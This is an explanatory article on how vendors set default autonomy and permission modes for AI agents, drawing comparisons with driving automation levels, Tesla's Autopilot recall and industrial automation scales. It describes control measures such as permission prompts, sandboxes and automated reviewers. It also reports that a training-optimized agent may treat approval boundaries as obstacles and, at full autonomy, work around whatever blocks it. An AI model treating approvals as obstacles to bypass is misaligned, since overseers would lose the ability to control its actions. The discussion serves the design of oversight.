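# Choosing default autonomy levels for deployed AI agents

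## Autonomy levels, default settings and the cost of asking

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a person's request, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites. Its autonomy level is how far it will act without a person's involvement. An agent can ask before each action, act freely within limits, or act without asking, and many products let people switch between such settings. The default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. The vendor (the company that makes the agent) normally picks the default. The deployer (the organization that puts the agent to work) and the user (the person who gives it tasks) can often change the setting.

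The word "agent" has no agreed definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two vendors' definitions. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. To show that this vagueness has practical effects, Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues (2026), whose participants were unsure about their own role during a task. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go. The default setting determines much of how far the agent will go, whether or not the user knows which setting is on.

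### The working loop

An agent's model runs in a loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the one behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model receives the request, instructions and a list of tools. It replies with text, tool calls (structured requests to run a command, read a file and so on), or both. The surrounding software runs each call and returns the output to the model, which replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls.

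A model asked to fix the failing tests in auth.ts might first run the test suite and find three failures. It then reads the source and test files, edits the source, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its last reply is a sentence reporting the fix. A bigger job, such as reorganizing a login module, can take dozens of such tool calls.

The model requests actions and ordinary software carries them out, so a person or another program can intervene before an action runs. A permission prompt shows the proposed action to a person, who approves or refuses it. If the person refuses, the model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

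A sandbox, by contrast, is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network that the agent can reach, and it holds whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which defines the technical boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. The boundary also covers any program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. In the auth.ts example, running the tests and editing the source would stay inside a sandbox that covers the project folder, so the agent would not need to ask. It would have to ask only to download a missing package, and only if the sandbox blocked network access.

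An automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions, can answer that request instead of a person. In Codex, the reviewer sees only requests at the sandbox boundary and returns a decision with a rationale. After a denial, the main agent is instructed to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls using this reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it uses a separate agent because training optimizes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer's only job is to judge the action.

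Vendors bundle these controls into permission modes, named settings that determine which actions an agent may take without asking the user. Claude Code has a Manual mode that asks before most edits and commands, a mode that accepts file edits, a planning mode, and an auto mode in which an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts. If the server-side reviewer returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions.

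People can also step in after an agent starts acting. A Claude Code user can interrupt a running command, and can rewind file edits because the software saves a copy of each file before changing it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. That difference matters a good deal in deciding when an agent should ask, because a mistake that takes ten seconds to undo hardly justifies an interruption.

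### Autonomy, capability and tools

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A highly capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre agent can have high autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task.

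They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator can do very little, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent with a browser, a terminal and a file system that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. So a vendor worried about some action has at least two options. It can remove the tool, or keep it and make the agent ask.

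Lassiter and Bent likewise treat autonomy and interaction with the environment as distinct dimensions, but they describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Their definition suits researchers who want to measure what a system can do. The design-based definition is more useful for defaults, because a vendor sets a default and can revise it overnight without changing the model. Capability still matters to the choice, since an agent that makes more mistakes gives its user more reason to want a prompt.

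### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, and they illustrate the scale with an example in which only that role changes. At every level, the agent has the same model, computer and tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and control of a graphical interface), and the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

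1. User as operator. The user plans and does the work, with help on demand. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarizes reports at the click of a button and offers code completions once the user starts plotting data. It carries out none of its own suggestions until the user approves them.

2. User as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarizes reports while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports it and the user decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's share at any point.

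3. User as consultant. The agent plans and executes, and turns to the user for direction. The user might want to see the research questions before any quantitative work begins, so the agent drops that step from its plan. It asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.

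4. User as approver. The agent displays its plan for information only. It contacts the user when it hits something it cannot resolve alone, such as a login screen or an analysis tool that needs a key, or when an action needs sign-off. Before writing the report it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for a yes. A level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

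5. User as observer. The agent finds the literature, downloads government datasets, writes the analysis code and polishes the report through several rewrites. It works around whatever blocks it. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues do not rank these levels from worse to better. They think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where errors do little harm. They say the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except in closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and with material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse. They leave open two questions about level 4 that bear on defaults: how to keep approval from turning into rubber-stamping, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential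 enough to need approval.

The scale is a little coarse for comparing permission settings, because it tracks who makes the plan as well as who approves the actions. A coding agent that plans everything itself could count as level 4 whether it stops before every command or only before a payment. Those two products would feel very different to use, in large part because one would prompt the user far more often.

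### Where 30 products stood at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The levels differed by product type.

| Type of product | Number | Typical levels | Individual products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 | ChatGPT Agent 2–4, Claude Code 1–4 |
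| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Perplexity Comet 4–5 |
| Enterprise platforms, while a person builds the agent | 13 | 1–2 | HubSpot Breeze 1–3 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | – | 3–5 | HubSpot Breeze 5 |

The range of autonomy within a single product matters as much as the differences between product types. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both count as chat applications, but both exceed the typical range for that type. Staufer and colleagues worry that people who use the same window to get answers and to have an agent act on websites may not anticipate which requests will trigger real actions. On enterprise platforms, autonomy jumps at deployment. Someone configures the agent by hand, and afterwards an incoming email or a database change triggers it with nobody present. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in background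 workflows without approval.

In the Index, three of the 30 products, all command-line agents for developers, required confirmation for sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop option. Only nine products had a documented sandbox or virtual machine. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents at frontier levels of autonomy have any disclosed safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

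Seven of the researchers coded each product from public documentation, demos and correspondence, without testing it. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and only four companies sent substantive corrections. The Index excluded products below level 2. For platforms that build agents, the coders rated the most capable version a customer could readily configure. The levels therefore show what people could get a product to do, which may be well above its default setting. The Index is also partly out of date. It describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with explicit approval for edits and commands, but by November 2026 that was no longer its usual starting mode.

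### When a prompt is worth its cost

The problem of deciding when software should interrupt someone predates language models. Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

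Horvitz chose among these by expected utility: the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability. Suppose an unwanted action leaves the user worse off by some loss, compared with no action, and a wanted action leaves the user better off by some gain. Acting then beats doing nothing once the probability that the user wants it exceeds

p* = loss / (loss + gain).

If an unwanted action would do three times as much harm as a wanted one would do good, the system should be at least 75% sure before it acts. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action, but it is worth less to them than doing what they wanted. The system therefore needs two confidence thresholds. It should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the upper one. An unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on other work, so the system should then be surer before it acts.

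LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz observed that thresholds set by hand still imply a set of utilities. Permission modes imply utilities too. A vendor that ships an agent with a prompt before every command has implicitly weighed its users' time against the damage a command might do.

For an agent already at work on a request, the choice narrows to acting or asking first. Four quantities settle it. Let p be the probability that the action is unwanted, H the harm if an unwanted action goes through, c the cost of one prompt, and d the probability that a person who sees the prompt catches an unwanted action. Then:

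- acting unasked costs pH on average
- asking costs c + p(1 − d)H, since the person pays for every prompt and some unwanted actions still get through

Asking is worthwhile only when c is less than pdH. This condition adds the person's catch rate, d, to Horvitz's scheme, which gives asking a single value in each case and does not separate out the chance that the person answers wrongly.

An example with invented values shows how much depends on the share of unwanted actions the person catches. Suppose one action in a thousand is unwanted (p = 0.001), an unwanted action does $5,000 of harm (H), and a prompt costs $0.50 (c), or about half a minute at $60 an hour. Acting without asking then costs $5.00 per action on average. If the person catches 90% of unwanted actions, asking costs $1.00, made up of $0.50 for the prompt and $0.50 of remaining harm. If the person catches only 5%, the remaining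 harm is $4.75 and the total is $5.25, so the user would be slightly better off without prompts. The break-even catch rate is c/(pH), which is 10% here.

Whether a prompt is worthwhile depends as much on the harm an action could do as on the user's attention. If the user catches 90% of bad actions, a prompt is worth its cost for any action that could do more than about $556 of harm. If the user catches only 5%, the threshold is $10,000. For a file edit that the user can rewind, with a harm of perhaps $20, even the attentive user should not see a prompt, because it would save less than two cents on average. This supports asking about some kinds of action and not others. A sandbox reduces the harm, H, by limiting what a bad action can touch. However, Anthropic's engineering blog describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that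 requires network access breaks the isolation.

An automated reviewer needs a few more terms. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of all of them: the reviewer may let some risky actions through, it may block harmless ones, and it may add a little to cost and delay. Call its miss rate m, its false-block rate f, its running cost per action r, and the cost of one false block b. The expected cost per action is

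r + pmH + (1 − p)fb.

This example uses the earlier values and adds a hypothetical reviewer that misses 20% of unwanted actions and stops 1% of harmless ones. Each harmless action it stops costs $2, and the reviewer costs one cent to run.

| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Harm that remains | Total per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Prompt, person catches 90% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
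| Prompt, person catches 5% | $0.50 | $4.75 | $5.25 |
| Automated reviewer | $0.03 | $1.00 | $1.03 |

On these numbers, the reviewer's total cost is about the same as an attentive person's and much lower than an inattentive person's, though it misses twice as much as the attentive person. Expensive false blocks can change this result. If a false block halts an overnight job and costs $50 instead of $2, the reviewer's total rises to about $1.51. The miss rate also varies from case to case. Anthropic expects misses where the user's intent is ambiguous or the model lacks context about the user's systems, and H may well be largest in those cases.

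A prompt takes up a person's reading time and may also leave the agent idle until somebody answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can search for it or ask a person who takes a while to reply. The best policy depends on how many searches have failed, with one cut-off before the agent has asked and another afterwards. When the penalty for submitting a question is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. By the same reasoning, a permission prompt that stops all work delays the agent far more than one that lets it work on something else.

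*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) credits earlier mixed-initiative work for the expected-utility comparison and gives separate weights to interruption, questioning, faulty execution and loss of privacy. But it also sets a hard limit: an agent that does not know whether it has authorization may ask for it but may not act. On that view, some prompts exist to obtain consent, and a low catch rate is no reason to drop them. The expected-cost rule does not account for consent unless H includes the lack of it.

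A more serious problem is that the arithmetic assumes d stays the same however many prompts a person sees. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing human-factors research finding that large volumes of confirmation prompts induce automation bias (people defer to the machine) and alarm fatigue. If attention does wear down, each extra prompt makes the others less effective. Suppose a person sees 100 prompts for actions with the risk used above, which together carry $500 of expected harm, and catches 90% of the unwanted actions. If adding 100 prompts about trivial edits lowers the catch rate to 60%, the harm that gets through rises by $150. That is $1.50 for each added prompt, three times what the prompt costs in time. A vendor would miss this cost if it tested each prompt separately.

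## Driving: automation levels, partly automated cars and features that switch on by themselves

A permission prompt's value depends on how often the person who sees it catches a mistake. Drivers have done this kind of supervision in partly automated cars on public roads for about a decade. The car steers and brakes, and the driver must watch and step in when it gets something wrong. Crash reports, onboard video and vehicle logs give investigators a fuller record of the results than anything available for software agents.

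### The six SAE levels

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from the engineering standards body SAE International that engineers mostly call J3016. Its levels divide the "dynamic driving task" between the driver and the car. This task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it. The levels also assign the fallback, which is what has to happen when something breaks or the car leaves the conditions it was built for.

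| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1, driver assistance | Feature controls one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | Feature controls both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
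| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any that a human driver could manage |

The limited conditions in the last column are the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* describes this as when and where a feature is designed to function. It can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives a level 2 example of a traffic jam assistant that combines cruise control and lane centering but works only in freeway jams.

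Level 4 and level 5 differ only in their domain, so a level 4 label means little unless the domain is given. A slow shuttle on one street and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be level 4. When a level 4 car that only drives itself on highways reaches the end of one, the person inside will often choose to drive. If nobody does, the system has to bring the car to a reasonably safe state, such as a stop.

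A level also applies to a feature rather than a whole car, as EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* points out, though advertising can easily obscure this. The same car can be at level 2 on the highway and level 0 ten minutes later in a side street. SAE International notes that warnings fall outside the scale because they neither drive the car nor change the driver's role. Features that intervene to avoid a crash, such as automatic emergency braking, can appear in a car at any level.

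### Why level 3 moves responsibility

At level 2 the driver still does part of the driving, even with both hands idle. In the role table of Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver supervises the system, decides when it is appropriate to switch it on, and takes over immediately whenever necessary. The car may not warn the driver of the need to take over.

At level 3 the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, including the watching. The driver becomes a "fallback-ready user", who has to respond when the system asks for help. If a level 2 car drives into a stopped truck, the driver has failed to do something that the design left to the driver. If a level 3 car does the same within its design domain, the system has failed. (Who pays is a separate matter, which courts and national laws settle.)

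According to an earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a level 3 car can do all the driving within its domain but may be unable to handle every breakdown or every exit from that domain. It still needs a person for those cases, so it issues a request to intervene.

Level 2 requires more continuous attention from the driver than level 3, even though it is less automated. An agent that runs without prompts while its user is expected to follow the log is roughly at level 2, while one that works alone and reliably stops to ask is closer to level 3. In both fields, the hard part is getting the system to ask for human help reliably.

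The standard's levels are not recommendations about which level to use. Under the standard, the manufacturer determines a feature's level and design domain and defines its proper use. "Level 2" therefore describes how the manufacturer intended to divide the work, not whether drivers do their share or whether a driver should switch the feature on for a particular trip. A higher level isn't necessarily safer, since a carmaker could build an excellent level 2 feature and a clumsy level 3 one. Feng and colleagues likewise treat their levels for agents as design choices, without ranking them.

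### Autopilot and the drivers who were supposed to be watching

Tesla's Autopilot was a level 2 system made of two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. In 2021 the US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after Teslas ran into emergency vehicles parked on highways. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002.

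The early findings pointed to driver inattention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that, in the available video, the emergency vehicles or their crews were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but the data showed no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision.

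The full analysis covered 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how the agency worked through them. For 446 crashes, investigators made a detailed assessment from onboard video, event recorders and data logs. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives, with video and logs for some. They set aside 489 of the 956, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

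- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These caused 14 deaths.
- In 145, the car lost traction with Autosteer on, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

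| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds, so more than half of these drivers had a fair amount of room to react. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. In March 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA judged that both the bus and the child would have been visible in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

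The analysis is good evidence about how human supervision fails but very weak evidence about how often, because it includes only crashes. The sample leaves out drivers who noticed a stopped truck and braked, and nobody knows how many there were, so the 82% is not a failure rate for supervision.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, attributes the problem to a mismatch between drivers' confidence in Autopilot and its weak checks on their attention. Drivers gained that confidence because Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving. The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's engagement monitoring at the time. That monitoring measured hands on the steering wheel, and some drivers found it easy to fool, AgriNews (2023) reported. Even when drivers don't try to fool it, a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that they are looking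 at the road.

NHTSA compared Tesla's Autopilot with other makers' level 2 systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver nudged the steering in the other cars the agency tested, lane centering paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which gave drivers a reason not to adjust the steering themselves. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

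The accidental switch-offs are a case of mode confusion, in which a person believes a system is in one state when it is in another. A driver pulled on the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed and presumably felt much the same, though Autosteer was no longer keeping it in the lane. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the impact came less than five seconds later.

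### A safety fix that drivers had to switch on

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for about two million cars, covering every model it had made with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA says its findings match Tesla's statement in the filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But AgriNews reports that Tesla disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and issued the update anyway.

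The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists:

1. an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, after which a steering override would cancel the cruise control as well as Autosteer
2. stricter attention requirements when approaching traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
3. closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
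4. a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
5. larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y

The single-pull option addressed mode confusion by cancelling both features at once, so the car would slow noticeably and the driver would realize that Autosteer was off. But Tesla left the option off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it back at any time, which NHTSA's testers did while driving. The drivers most at risk from mode confusion have not noticed the problem, so they seem unlikely to look for a setting that fixes it. NHTSA asked Tesla to justify the default and to count how many cars had the option on each week.

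NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six losses of traction and five accidental overrides. Without a mileage figure, that count cannot show whether the update helped. The agency's track tests are better evidence. With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had left them out of the recall. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called Tesla's fix an attempt at "the least possible remedy".

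By the end of January 2026, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an undated list of the agency's cases, shows an open inquiry into whether the update worked. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix for driverless taxis that drove past stopped school buses. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix too, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was installed.

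In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer, which had been standard for nearly seven years, on new cars (Electrek, 2026). According to Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States*, new cars come with cruise control, but automatic steering requires a $99-a-month subscription to Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also needs a supervising driver. Electrek attributed the change to pressure on demand and profits. The change could improve or reduce safety, since fewer new owners will have automatic steering, but those who pay for it will supervise a system that does more.

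NHTSA is also investigating how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. It has upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers more than three million cars and began from nine incidents, one of them fatal (E&E News, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). In August 2026 the agency was still collecting Tesla's answers (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

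### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

A defect investigation cannot settle this, since it starts from crashes. Tesla's published crash rates don't settle it either, because they generally count only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has found little sign that lane centering prevents crashes. In July 2024, IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of insurance claims and police-reported crashes for Nissan, BMW and Mini cars with different sets of features. Cars with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had fewer crashes, but those that also had lane centering showed no convincing further reduction. Nissan Rogues with lane centering did have fewer crashes by some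 measures, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers seldom use it, so something else about those cars is a likelier explanation.

One plausible reason is that drivers do other things when the car helps them drive. In a 2021 field trial, Ian Reagan of IIHS and colleagues lent 20 volunteers in Massachusetts a car for a month. Half had a car with adaptive cruise control only, and the others had a Volvo that could also center itself in the lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using lane centering as they had been at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten people in one model of car is a small sample, but the result is worrying for anybody setting a default, because a test on first-day users would have missed most of the effect.

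Drivers may also learn to respond to attention warnings without paying more attention. In a 2024 study, IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed. The drivers may have become more attentive or just quicker to nudge the wheel. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that such reminders change behavior, but that better safeguards are needed before the change amounts to attentive driving.

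IIHS began rating those safeguards in March 2024. It looked at whether a system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly and insistently it issues reminders, what it does if the driver never responds, and whether it lets the driver share the steering. It also checked that the automation cannot be used when the seat belt is unfastened or emergency braking is off. IIHS rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, including both of Tesla's. Two were marginal, and only one, on the Lexus LS, was acceptable. IIHS rated designs against a checklist and has yet to show that cars with better ratings crash less. Still, the ratings suggest that weak monitoring was common outside Tesla too, which is somewhat at odds with NHTSA's description of Tesla's monitoring as an outlier.

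### Aids that start switched on

Collision warnings and lane-keeping aids usually come switched on, and drivers can turn most of them off. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked the settings of nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealers for service. Among cars with each feature, front crash prevention was on in 93%, but lane systems were on in only 51%. The lane figure was much higher in a later count, so 51% describes early systems rather than current ones.

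Collision warnings and lane systems were both on by default, but owners kept the collision warnings and turned off the lane systems about half the time. Annoyance is the obvious explanation. A collision warning stays silent on most trips, while an early lane system might beep at every bend that a driver cut slightly. Research on defaults finds that people tend to keep what they are given, but these drivers had a reminder every few minutes to change the setting.

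European Union Regulation 2019/2144 requires intelligent speed assistance, a system that reads road signs or uses map data to find the speed limit and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The rule has applied to new models since July 2022 and to every new car since July 2024. Carmakers may use a sound, a vibration, a push back from the accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in speed, but the driver must always be able to go faster. The driver may also switch the system off, but it must be on again the next time the car starts.

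With an ordinary default, the owner changes the setting once and it stays changed. Under the EU rule, the alerts come back on for every trip, so a driver who dislikes them has to turn them off each time. At two trips a day and three seconds a time, that takes only about 36 minutes a year. Because the system resets, someone who silences it after it misreads a sign does not lose it for good, and neither does the next person to drive the car.

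The same regulation is stricter about emergency braking and emergency lane keeping. These too must switch back on every time the car starts, and a driver can turn them off only one at a time, through a sequence of actions. But drivers must be able to silence the warning sounds easily without disabling the function. This is sensible, because a driver irritated by the sounds can stop them without losing the protection.

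The rule is much clearer than how many drivers switch speed assistance off on a typical day. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for the requirement, has estimated that speed assistance could reduce collisions by 30% and deaths by 20%. The benefit depends on drivers leaving it on, and older trials give some reason to doubt that they will. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten reported in 2012 that a speed limiter drivers could override reduced excessive speeding in British trials, but that drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps needed most. A default that people can turn off will usually have the least effect on those who most want to turn it off.

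### What carries over to software agents

The biggest difference between cars and agents is the time a person has to react. A coding agent can stop before a risky command and wait hours for an answer, but a car at 70 mph cannot stop in its lane and wait, so a level 2 system has to rely on a person who is already watching. The driving evidence is therefore a poor guide to how well people answer prompts that block an action, but a better guide to how well they monitor agents that run freely. Monitoring may work less well for agents than for cars, because an agent can delete a remote database faster than anyone can read the log line.

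Some of the failures don't depend on speed. A click on "approve" is about as weak a sign of attention as a hand on the wheel, so a vendor that counts clicks will learn as little as Tesla did from its steering sensor. Mode confusion can happen with agents too, since a user who changed a setting last week may believe that the agent still asks before it runs commands. Vendors could copy the EU's reset and return an agent to a cautious mode at the start of every session, but users who had good reasons for their choice would have to change the setting back each time.

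Design domains apply only partly to AI agents. In Europe, a level 3 lane-keeping system needs official approval under UN Regulation 157, which originally allowed it to work only up to 60 km/h. An agent's permission mode has no comparable approval. But Autopilot's written design domain did little to restrict its use, since drivers could engage it away from highways and in the slippery conditions that Tesla advised against. A sandbox is better in this respect than most of what carmakers offered, because the software enforces the boundary whatever the user believes about it.

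Under a standing order from NHTSA, carmakers must also report any fatal crash in which a level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed a median in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The police described a driver who had lost control, and no news report mentioned automation. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to the federal data and found that Tesla had recorded the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The filing does not establish that the system caused the crash, and Tesla had redacted parts of it. NHTSA has also questioned Tesla about late reports, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. Even so, the order put on record a fact that would otherwise have stayed with the manufacturer.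 By contrast, when an AI agent wipes a folder, the public usually hears of it only if the user posts about it.

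## Industrial control: what half a century of automation scales found

Engineers graded machines by how much they do unaided long before SAE published its driving levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces today's autonomy levels for AI agents to a 1978 report on underwater robots. Since then, psychologists have tested how operators perform at different levels of automation. People who run refineries and power stations have also learned, sometimes after explosions, how many interruptions one person can handle.

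### Ten levels

In the 1970s, divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could work, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied undersea jobs alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied a compromise in which an operator on the surface controls a vehicle or mechanical arm and hands part of the work to a computer. They set out ten ways to divide a task between the operator and the computer. The list below follows the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made standard in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

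1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to tell the person.
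10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

A permission prompt puts an agent at level 5. Level 6 can look almost the same on screen, since the person sees the same proposal and can stop it, but the action goes ahead if they don't respond. Suppose the action from the earlier example, with $5.00 of expected harm, is proposed to a user who catches 90% of unwanted actions when present but is away half the time. At level 5 the action waits for the user, so $0.50 of expected harm remains, plus the cost of the delay. At level 6 the action goes ahead whenever the user is away, so $2.75 remains. The veto window at level 6 therefore suits actions that are urgent or easy to reverse.

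A single number from one to ten poorly describes a machine that does a lot but decides little. At Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, T. L. Brooks was building an arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick or pressing stop. Otherwise, the arm made every movement itself, following decisions a person had made in advance.

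### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each has its own level of automation, so a designer can automate one heavily and leave another to the operator. Suppose the cooling-water flow to a chemical reactor is falling and the reactor is heating up.

| Function | Mostly human | Mostly automatic |
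|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator reads the temperature and flow gauges | The computer scans every sensor and highlights those that have moved |
| Analysing it | The operator works out that a pump is failing | The computer diagnoses the pump and predicts when the reactor will overheat |
| Deciding | The operator chooses between the standby pump, a lower feed rate and a shutdown | The computer selects the standby pump |
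| Acting | The operator opens the valves and starts the pump | The computer runs the start-up sequence |

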